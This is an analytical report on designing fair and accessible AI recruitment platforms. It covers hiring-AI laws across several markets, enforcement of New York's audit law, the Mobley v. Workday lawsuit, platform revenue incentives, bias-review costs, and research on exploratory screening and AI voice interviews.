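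The platform then needs an equivalent option for people who can't use the standard one. One of Sheard's recruiters let some candidates interview by phone instead of video if they were more comfortable that way. D.K. was afraid that asking Intuit to waive the HireVue interview could hurt her chances. A platform can reduce that fear by offering every applicant the same choice of video, phone or typed answers, without asking for a reason, and by describing each format and its time limits before they choose.

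Employers could still penalise people who choose the less common route, perhaps unintentionally. A typed answer may look less enthusiastic than a spoken one. The platform can reduce this risk by giving assessors one set of criteria and a transcript of every answer, which the applicant has had a chance to correct. It should also compare shortlisting rates between the routes. A lower rate for typed answers would be a reason to have a second assessor score a sample, though it wouldn't prove that assessors were biased, since different people choose each route.

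The platform should also record each request for an adjustment, including what the applicant asked for, what she got, how long it took and whether it worked. If a log recorded only that Intuit told D.K. to turn on subtitles, its answer would have looked like a success. The platform should keep these records away from the people choosing whom to hire, and look for patterns in them. If 30 people ask for more time on the same test, the time limit is probably too short for many others who didn't ask.

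Finally, the platform should count how many people start and finish each step. To compare disabled applicants and second-language speakers with other applicants, it has to ask about disability and first language at the start, because a question at the end would miss everyone who gave up. The question should be optional, and employers shouldn't see the answers. Detecting screen readers automatically instead would amount to guessing at someone's health without consent.

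A recruitment platform can find barriers even if few applicants answer its questions. It can look for pages where many applicants time out or get the same error message repeatedly, and ask applicants who quit partway through whether something stopped them. It can also give a random half of applicants twice as long for a test. If more of them finish than in the other half, and employers are just as satisfied with the people they shortlist, the original limit was keeping out suitable applicants.

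## Meeting different laws in different markets

A platform can lawfully give every applicant more time for a test almost anywhere. Measuring results by ethnicity, or ranking people higher because of their sex, is harder to do lawfully across all the countries where it operates.

A hypothetical platform uses one model to rank applicants in New York, Dublin and Sydney. Employers in New York who rely mainly on the ranking need a yearly audit by race and sex. In Dublin, the platform can use ethnicity data to look for bias only under strict EU conditions, which make it hard to share the data with an outside auditor. In Sydney, it needs each applicant's consent to use that data. If the platform found that the model underrates women and moved them up the list in all three cities, it could try to defend this in Sydney as a special measure to achieve equality, which Australian law allows, but in New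 York a man who lost his place could sue for sex discrimination.

### Duties in eight markets

The table summarises the main duties as of December 2026. It leaves out US federal discrimination law, which applies in all five American markets.

| Market | Main duties | Date | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly independent bias audit by race and sex, a published summary, and notice to candidates | Enforced since July 5, 2023 | Employers and employment agencies |
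| Illinois | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect, no zip codes as proxies, and notice that AI is in use | January 1, 2026 | Employers |
| California | Civil rights rules: no discriminatory automated systems, and records kept for four years. Privacy rules: notice, access and opt-outs for some automated decisions | October 1, 2025 (civil rights); January 1, 2027 (privacy) | Employers and their agents; businesses under the state's privacy law |
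| Colorado | 2024 act: reasonable care to prevent discrimination, impact assessments, notice and appeals | Postponed to June 30, 2026; check for later changes | Developers and users of the software |
| Connecticut | Written notice about the tool and its data. Using a tool is no defence to a discrimination claim | October 1, 2027 (notice) | Employers that use the tools |
| European Union | Risk management, data checks, documentation and human oversight | December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2, 2026 | Providers, with separate duties for employers |
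| United Kingdom | No direct discrimination or unjustified indirect discrimination, and safeguards for significant decisions made only by software | In force | Employers and services that help people find work |
| Australia | No unlawful discrimination. Privacy policies must describe significant automated decisions | In force; privacy policies from December 10, 2026 | Employers and recruiters; organisations under the Privacy Act |

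Illinois employers already have to give notice, but they don't yet have detailed rules on how. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the state published draft rules for comment and then postponed them in June 2026. The ban on zip codes as proxies also affects platforms that rank people by how near they live to a job.

Connecticut's notice must give the tool's trade name and purpose, the kind of decision, the data it analyses and their sources, and the employer's contact details. Cunningham and Witt note that lawmakers dropped a plan to make employers explain the main reasons for a rejection. The law doesn't require a bias audit, but courts can consider evidence of testing in discrimination claims. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the rule that AI is no defence took effect on October 1, 2026. Cunningham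 and Witt give a date one year later for the law's framework, but an employer would be unwise to count on it.

Colorado's entry needs the most care because the state had already moved the start of its act from February to June 2026. A platform should confirm which version applies before designing for it.

The EU's delay gives platforms 16 more months to meet the rules for high-risk AI. These rules will cover software that targets job advertisements and software that filters or evaluates applicants. Ordinary discrimination and data protection law applies in the meantime. For example, the Dutch ruling against Meta's advertisement delivery was about equal treatment and did not depend on the high-risk rules.

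Britain and Australia have no law specifically about AI in hiring. Britain's Equality Act covers services that help people find work, so a platform can be liable directly as well as through its customers. In Australia, the new duty on privacy policies applies when software makes, or does something substantially and directly related to making, a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. A ranking that determines who gets an interview might well qualify.

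Many of these duties fall on employers, who can't meet them without information that only the platform has. An employer in Connecticut can't list the sources of a ranking model's data unless the platform supplies the list. A platform could prepare one set of facts about each feature and use it for every market's notices.

### What New York's law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is the best test so far of whether a legal duty to audit has any effect. It bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

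The employer has to publish a summary of the results and the date when it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, as Wright and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance*.

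The law doesn't stop an employer from using a tool that does badly in an audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers don't have to take any specific action after an audit, although other discrimination laws still apply. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they collected.

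DCWP also bars auditors from using inferred demographic data, so LinkedIn's method of estimating ethnicity could not be used in a New York audit, however well it protected members' privacy.

An employer can rely on an audit that pools several companies' data if the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rules may allow this, although pooled results reveal little about any one employer.

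A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs $500 to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and Wright and colleagues calculate that these daily penalties could total at most $547,500 a year. Failing to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so the real maximum may be higher.

### How employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under City of New York rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

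- It relies only on the tool's score, label or ranking.
- It gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had led to.

Suppose two freight companies in New York use the same ranking model to hire payroll officers. The first says the ranking counts for 40% of its decision, experience for 30% and a test for 30%. Under New York's rules, it needs an audit because the ranking has more weight than either of the others. The second says the ranking and experience count for 40% each and the test for 20%. The second doesn't need an audit, because the ranking has no more weight than experience. HR managers seldom assign percentages to their reasons, so an employer can describe its process in whatever way keeps it outside the law.

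The second company's description might be sincere, but people who make the final choice themselves may still copy the software's bias, as Wilson and colleagues found. A rule based on how much weight employers say they give a tool misses this influence.

The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific job. DCWP says an employer doesn't need an audit to search a bank of résumés, contact possible candidates or invite applications. Advertisement delivery, job recommendations and a badge like SEEK's would therefore usually fall outside the law. Software that only transcribes interviews would usually fall outside it too, even though its errors can lower an applicant's score.

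Wright and colleagues studied the results five months after enforcement began. They had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

This doesn't mean 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided the law didn't cover theirs. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, sent notices by email, or put the audit on a page the students missed. Some may have run an audit and hidden it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one the law doesn't cover.

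Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, into November 2024, and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law would not cover all of it. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some to avoid them.

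Employers also have a financial reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Publishing a low impact ratio could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, which can cost far more than the city's fines. An employer that never tests its tool has no ratio to publish. A better law would make the duty depend on what the software does, such as whether it scores or ranks applicants. It would also require employers that claim an exemption to file their reasons with the city. Officials could then check those reasons, which they can't do when an employer posts nothing.

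### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller audited how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller concluded that enforcement was ineffective.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Most job seekers would have had nothing to report anyway, because they can't see whether an employer used a tool or how much weight it gave the result.

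DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data, and where companies had posted the results. No tribunal has ruled on these possible violations. Because all 32 companies had published audits, the review did not cover employers that should have published one and didn't, which are probably the worse offenders.

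DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since a department that rarely looks for violations is unlikely to find them. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, get technical help from the city's technology office and check whether audits are up to date. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers also expect more structured enforcement.

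The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since called for a study and public report on how algorithmic and automated decision tools affect employees.

### Mobley v. Workday

Most of these laws put the main duties on employers. A lawsuit in California may establish when the software supplier is also liable.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. He alleges disparate impact, the US term for indirect discrimination, in which a practice that applies to everyone puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. He therefore doesn't have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate.

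Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* gives the early history of the lawsuit. The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley rewrite it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but she let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley had received some rejections outside business hours and within an hour of applying, which made it plausible that software had rejected him. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, supported him at this stage. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the EEOC cited its own guidance on AI, which it later deleted.

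In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a "collective". Each person has to opt in, whereas a class action normally includes everyone who fits its definition. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) sets out Workday's three main objections and Lin's answers.

Workday argued first that its software doesn't recommend anyone, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation. Lin pointed out that Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool compares applicants' skills with a job and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone with a "low" label could count as not recommended, even if the software can't reject anyone by itself.

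Workday also argued that employers use its tools differently, and that applicants differ in their qualifications and in how often employers reject them. Lin answered that all the applicants had allegedly competed on unequal terms because of the same system, and that the court could decide for everyone at once whether that system disadvantages older people. Workday warned that the collective might include "hundreds of millions" of people. She replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep the victims from hearing about the case.

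This was a low bar, because Lin was deciding whether Mobley had made substantial allegations and hadn't yet weighed the full evidence. In July 2025 she added applicants scored or ranked by HiredScore, which Workday had bought. The deadline for joining was March 7, 2026, according to *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from Mobley's lawyers at Wiggins Childs. More than 15,000 people joined.

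### The rulings of 2026

Several 2026 rulings matter to other platforms. In March, Lin dismissed parts of an expanded complaint and let others continue. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

In May, another judge ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over data from its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated them and used the results. The ruling may encourage companies to test their software, since they won't automatically have to give bad results to the other side. It also lets a company publish flattering audits and keep other tests secret, although nothing shows that Workday has done this. A company that wants to rely on its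 tests in court will usually have to give up some of that secrecy.

In June, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this could protect applicants who live and apply for jobs in other states. Under that law, Workday can also be liable for its own conduct, whether or not an employer is. Workday had argued that California's law didn't apply. At a hearing, Lin called this "odd" and said it would expose the company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

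Workday also disputed whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age. Lin ruled that they can, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360 reported.

### Workday's attempt to break up the case

By September 2026 the plaintiffs were also seeking class status for Black job seekers, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Their proposed nationwide classes cover race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, Workday asked Lin to reject these classes and to break up the age collective. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the two filings.

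Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says the case combines three tools that two companies built and trained on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. A court would therefore have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an employer's agent. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective.

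That last argument is probably Workday's best, because a tool can't have harmed an applicant if the employer never switched it on. But applicants don't have the records that would show whether an employer used it, so some of the evidence may be missing because Workday or its customers didn't record it or hand it over.

Workday also disputes that its tools caused the rejections, because the plaintiffs' statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools and nearly 500 that hadn't. This would be strong evidence if it compared the success rates of all applicants. But the statements come from people who say that almost every employer rejected them, so they would describe both groups of employers in the same way even if the tools had reduced older people's chances.

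Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained don't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. This is a serious gap in an age discrimination case, though it might be possible to estimate applicants' ages from graduation dates, as the parties did in an earlier case against Google that Lin cited. Having no demographic data may help a platform in court, but it also leaves the platform unable to show that its software is fair.

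Lin will hear both matters on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their claims individually, and few people can afford to sue a large software company over one rejection. The case could then end for most of them without a decision on whether the software discriminated. If she keeps the collective together, the plaintiffs will still have to prove that the software discriminated.

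### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Mobley's legal theory has lost the federal government's support. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to eliminate this kind of liability as far as possible. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In June 2026, the Justice Department also issued an opinion against the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

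Another order, signed in January 2025, ended a 1965 requirement that federal contractors take affirmative action on race and sex. Contractors must now certify that they run no diversity programmes that break discrimination law, and they can face heavy penalties if they certify falsely. In March 2025 the EEOC warned that employers may break the law if they choose people for interview lists because of race or sex. A recruitment platform whose customers include federal contractors can expect questions about any feature that balances lists by race or sex.

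The law still stands, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main federal employment statute in 1991 and only Congress or the courts can remove it. Applicants can still sue, as Mobley has, and the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims over age since 2005. State laws also remain, including the Illinois ban on AI with discriminatory effects. An employer that stopped testing in 2025 because the EEOC had stopped pursuing such cases could therefore still lose a private lawsuit, or face a federal case if a future administration resumes them.

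Supporters of disparate-impact law argue that it removes pointless barriers. In the case that established it in 1971, a power company required a high school diploma for jobs that people without one were already doing well. The requirement excluded far more Black applicants than White ones. Supporters add that software has no intentions, so a law that punished only deliberate discrimination would rarely apply to it.

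The Trump administration argues that groups can have different results for many innocent reasons, and that fear of lawsuits pushes employers to hire by race to make their numbers look right. A gap alone doesn't make employers liable, because they can already defend a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. But proving this is expensive, so a cautious employer might adjust its numbers instead. This risk is a good reason to clarify how employers can defend a test, but a weaker reason to ignore a test that screens people out without predicting job performance.

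### Adjusting results by group

The two sides disagree most about remedies that treat people differently because of their group. LinkedIn, for example, adjusted a model's scores separately for men and women. Supporters would say this removed a bias against women, while opponents would say LinkedIn gave two people with the same original score different results because of their sex.

Since 1991, US federal law has banned employers from changing employment test scores, or using different cut-off scores, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts don't appear to have settled whether a ranking model's score counts as an employment test score. If it does, adjusting scores separately for each group would be very hard to defend in hiring, even if it made the scores more accurate.

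The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009. The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The court ruled that this was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results. But the court also said that before giving a test, employers can consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

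A platform can use that distinction if, for example, its tests show that the model gives low scores to people with overseas certificates, most of whom belong to one ethnic group. It can train the model to recognise the certificates, which helps anyone who has one, whatever their ethnicity. The team uses ethnicity only to find the fault, not to rank candidates. This is probably the easiest remedy to defend in every market in the table, though an American opponent could still object that race prompted the change.

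Fixes that ignore gender won't always be enough. At LinkedIn, they closed little of the gap. A platform that limits itself to such fixes for legal reasons should admit that it may be leaving most of a gap in place.

British and Australian law give more room to favour underrepresented groups. British employers can choose a candidate from an underrepresented group over someone equally qualified, if they consider each case individually and have no general policy of doing so. This might cover a manager's choice between two closely matched people, but probably not software that moves women up every list. Australia's exception for special measures is broader, though a platform would still need evidence of inequality and a reason to think the measure would reduce it. If the platform decides to re-rank lists there, it should keep the re-ranking separate from the model, as LinkedIn did. The platform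 can then switch it off for American vacancies without maintaining a different model for each country.

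## Weighing inclusion against cost and revenue

Even where the law allows a platform to re-rank a list, the platform has to consider the cost of the work and its effect on revenue. The effect on revenue depends largely on who the platform's customers are.

### How SEEK earns its money

SEEK had net revenue of A$1,198.9 million in the year to June 30, 2026, about 90% of it from job advertisements and add-ons for them, according to its *Appendix 4E and FY2026 Annual Report* (2026). Employers pay for these, while job seekers search and apply for free.

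SEEK sells employers Basic, Advanced and Premium job advertisements, and in Asia it also offers a free one with limited visibility. Advanced and Premium advertisements cost more but appear more prominently in search results, and SEEK uses AI to target them at suitable candidates. It prices each advertisement individually, based partly on how likely the advertisement is to lead to a hire and how hard it is to find a qualified applicant.

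SEEK's three strategic goals are more placements, a higher average price per advertisement, and revenue that grows faster than costs. The average price rose 18% in the 2026 financial year, while the number of paid advertisements fell in Australia and Asia. SEEK's growth therefore depends on convincing employers that an advertisement is worth more than it used to be.

This gives SEEK a good reason to find people whom employers would otherwise overlook, at least for jobs that are hard to fill. If a hospital can't find nurses, a model that recognises overseas experience makes a placement more likely, and SEEK can charge more for the advertisement. But if a payroll vacancy already has 40 qualified applicants, finding a forty-first adds almost nothing to revenue, even if the model has treated her unfairly.

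Selling visibility can also work against job seekers. A clerk may see a Premium advertisement above a Basic one, even when the Basic one is for a job that would suit her better.

The incentives also depend on which outcome a team tunes its models for. Clicks are the most convenient target because they arrive within seconds, while applications take days and placements take weeks, and the platform may never learn of a placement. But a model tuned for clicks tends to show people whatever others like them have clicked on, which is why Facebook showed mechanics' jobs mostly to men. A model tuned for applications may encourage people to apply for jobs they have little chance of getting. Placements are closer to what job seekers want, but a model that predicts them also learns whom employers prefer.

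SEEK lists biased or unfair AI among its principal risks because it could lead to legal liability, regulatory scrutiny and a loss of trust. It also built features for First Nations job seekers during the year. But the board's five priorities for the chief executive were strategy, productivity, an investment fund, the budget and the development of senior leaders, and none concerned fairness to job seekers. A product team that has to choose between a fairness test and a new paid feature would probably expect its managers to prefer the paid feature. A participant in the CSIRO workshop described this kind of pressure.

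### What the work costs

The table separates six kinds of cost. The examples are invented, although the one on slower releases uses SEEK's real revenue from job advertisements.

| Cost | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | A four-hour workshop for 20 people | 80 hours, plus the follow-up |
| Data collection | A paid research panel of 800 people | A$40,000 |
| Audits | An outside firm tests one feature once a year | A$30,000 a year |
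| Manual review | Staff spend three minutes on each advertisement that software flags | 292 hours for every 100,000 advertisements |
| Slower releases | A fairness test delays a change worth 0.5% of advertising revenue by two weeks | A$207,000 |
| Worse matches | Employers find fewer people they want to hire | Unknown until the team runs a trial |

Delaying a release to test it for fairness is the most expensive item with a known price, but teams can often avoid the delay. They normally try out a change on some users before releasing it to everyone, and they can compare groups during the same trial. The delay becomes expensive mainly when someone requests the fairness test after the trial has ended.

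When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together, these costs come to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The Commission expected organisations using such a system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These figures are rough, because lawmakers later changed the act, and they don't include revenue lost to delays or worse matches. Still, they suggest that a large platform can afford the paperwork and checks, though these could be a burden for a start-up with one product and few customers.

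### Reviewing flagged advertisements

Manual review can become expensive even when the software is fairly accurate. In an invented example, a platform checks 100,000 advertisements for biased wording, and 1% of them, or 1,000, are biased. Its detector catches 90% of the biased ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- Correct flags: 90% × 1,000 = 900
- False alarms: 5% × 99,000 = 4,950
- Total: 5,850 flags, of which 15% are right

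Reviewing the flags takes 292 hours at three minutes each. Most are false alarms because fair advertisements outnumber biased ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the fair ones adds many flags to review. At the workshop, SEEK's staff had raised a similar worry about automatic checks.

The platform could raise the score at which the detector flags an advertisement. Suppose the detector then catches 80% of the biased advertisements and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

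| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biased advertisements caught | 900 | 800 |
| Biased advertisements missed | 100 | 200 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 45% |
| Review time | 292 hours | 90 hours |

The higher threshold saves about 203 hours of work but misses another 100 biased advertisements, or about one for every two hours saved. Whether the saving is worth it depends on which advertisements are missed. Two hours is a lot of work to remove the word "dominant", given how little wording seems to affect who applies, but very little to deal with an advertisement that tells people over 50 not to apply.

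The platform could keep the original threshold for wording that may be illegal and use the higher one for style. It could also show employers a suggested rewording for the 4,060 advertisements between the two thresholds. This would take no staff time. But only about 2.5% of those advertisements are biased, so employers might soon learn to ignore the suggestions.

It is also hard to check how many biased advertisements the detector misses. At the original threshold, it leaves 94,150 advertisements unflagged and only 100 of them are biased, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged advertisements would contain about one biased advertisement. The team could test the detector better by writing several hundred biased advertisements of different kinds and seeing which ones it flags.

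### Screening that explores unfamiliar candidates

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested the common assumption that a more diverse shortlist must be a weaker one. They used 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about 10% of those they interviewed were hired.

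Li and colleagues built two models to choose whom to interview. The standard model picked the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

Score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

In a hypothetical case, one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% and an uncertainty of 2 points, for a score of 23.9. Another, with an unusual background, has a predicted chance of 15% and an uncertainty of 6 points, for a score of 26.8. The standard model ranks the first applicant higher, while the exploring model ranks the second higher. If the company interviews the second applicant, the model learns more about people with her background, and the uncertainty bonus for the next such applicant shrinks.

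Both models started with data from 2016 and 2017, then selected from people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. The table also includes two variations Li and colleagues tried.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |
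| Exploring model without race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | Slightly below 27% |
| Standard model with a quota | Close to their share of applicants, 13% | About 10% |

The exploring model's figures for diversity and hiring were both more than double the recruiters', although it was not instructed to increase diversity. Black and Hispanic applicants, and some characteristics associated with them, were rarer in the data, so these applicants received slightly larger exploration bonuses on average. If the applicants it chose had turned out to be weak, the model would have learned to choose fewer like them.

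This was a simulation using old records, so no applicant got an interview because of it. Li and colleagues knew the outcome only for people the recruiters had interviewed, so they estimated the rest from interviewed applicants with similar records. Those estimates would be misleading if the recruiters had noticed strengths that the data don't show. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. The applicants strict recruiters chose were no more likely to be hired than those lenient recruiters chose, which suggests that the recruiters weren't noticing such strengths.

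A more basic limitation is that "quality" here means being hired by the same company. Interviewers' own biases could have distorted that measure, and it is a poor guide to how well people did the job. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had performance ratings. The limited data showed no sign that the recruiters had been picking better workers.

A platform in the United States would also have trouble using the main version, because that version considers race when scoring applicants. The version without race, ethnicity or gender is easier to defend, and it still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

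### Interviews conducted by AI

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a live experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. An AI voice agent was to interview 40,103 of the applicants, a human recruiter was to interview 13,557, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every case a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to offer a job.

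| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 103 more offers and 80 more people still in work a month later. *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), a revised version of the paper, adds that the people hired were no less productive. The AI covered more of the planned topics, which may have given recruiters more information. In a survey, 61% of PSG's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse, and 48% had predicted lower retention.

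About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an AI interview cost $1.30 at the lowest price they considered, compared with $2.48 for a human one. At that price, the company would need about 8,500 interviews to recover an assumed set-up cost of $10,000. At the highest AI price they considered, it would never recover that cost at local wages.

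The experiment is strong evidence that replacing human interviewers with AI can help a company without making applicants worse off on average, but much weaker evidence about inclusion. The main results don't compare offers to men and women, or to people with different accents or disabilities. The closest evidence is from a survey in which 3.3% of applicants interviewed by AI felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey.

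The jobs were also unusual in that they required fluent English and the interviews were short and highly structured. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best. He accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study, though the company had no role in the analysis and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

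### Where the goals do conflict

These two studies show that a company can sometimes gain on both counts, mainly because its existing process is poor. The recruiters in the first study were choosing people who usually didn't get hired, so there was plenty of room to improve. A platform with a good model already in place has less room for improvement.

In the first study, a badly designed quota lowered the estimated hiring rate from 32% to about 10%. It required the interviewees to match the make-up of each set of 100 applicants. Li and colleagues think the rate fell because good candidates don't arrive on a regular schedule. The quota made the company choose someone from a group when that group's applicants were weak, and limited how many it could choose when they were strong. Other representation rules may do less harm, since LinkedIn re-ranked its lists without a significant effect on recruiters'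 messages.

Even the exploring model had an estimated hiring rate five percentage points below the standard model's, although the estimates are too noisy to be sure of the difference and the gap had closed by the end of the period. A company that explores for itself bears any early loss but also gets the later benefit. On a job platform, one employer may spend an hour interviewing an unfamiliar candidate so that the model makes better recommendations to other employers, including competitors. An employer who pays for a single advertisement has little reason to accept that. The platform could spread these interviews across employers by giving unfamiliar candidates one or two places near the top of each list, or it could charge slightly less for vacancies that take part.

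The experiment in the Philippines also found a trade-off between applicants' convenience and recruiters' speed. Applicants could do AI interviews at any hour, and 78% of those who had a choice picked the AI. But recruiters took longer to review interviews they hadn't conducted. Among people who applied remotely and went on to start a job, the median wait between interview and offer was 6.7 days with AI and 2.6 days with a human. The whole process took a median of 22 days with AI and 19 with a human, though that difference could be due to chance.

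Applicants who chose the AI also had lower average test scores than those who chose a person. That gives employers a reason to hold the choice against applicants, so a platform that offers several interview formats should avoid telling employers which one an applicant picked.

### Deciding with a guardrail metric

PSG's recruiters guessed wrong about AI interviews, and a product team may be equally wrong about how an inclusive change will affect revenue. The team can check by running a trial with a guardrail metric, a measure that the change must not worsen by more than a margin fixed in advance.

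Suppose a platform stops its recommendation model from penalising career gaps so that more suitable jobs reach parents and disabled people. It will accept a loss of up to 1% of all applications. It tests the change on a random half of job seekers, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect on applications runs from −0.9% to +0.3%.

The change passes because even the largest loss in the interval is under 1%. The team hasn't shown that the change is harmless. The most likely effect is a loss of about 0.3%, which the platform had already decided was acceptable.

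Approving a change merely because its effect on applications was "not statistically significant" would be a mistake. A small trial might give an interval from −6% to +5%. The interval includes zero, so the effect isn't significant, but the platform could still be losing 6% of its applications. Under the guardrail, this trial would be inconclusive and the team would need more data.

The team has to fix the margin before anyone sees the results. Otherwise people can choose one that gives the answer they want, and the comparison no longer tests anything. A manager who disliked the change could look at the interval and say that the platform can't afford to lose more than 0.5%. If the interval had reached −1.6%, a supporter could have argued just as plausibly for a margin of 2%.

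Getting a narrow interval takes a lot of data. If applications arrive independently, the margin of error for the percentage change is roughly 1.96 × √(2/n), where n is the number of applications in each half. For the 0.6-point margin in this example, the team needs about 213,000 applications in each half, and more if many people apply several times.

The same trial would reveal much less about a small group. If First Nations people send 3% of applications, each half of the trial has about 6,400 from them, and the margin of error is 3.5 points. Their applications could fall by 3% without the team noticing. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service, in which results were equal overall but showed gaps by salary, age and combinations of characteristics. Differences in qualifications, which the audit had no data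 on, might explain some of the gaps. Even so, a platform that wants to catch such gaps in small groups should run its trials for longer.

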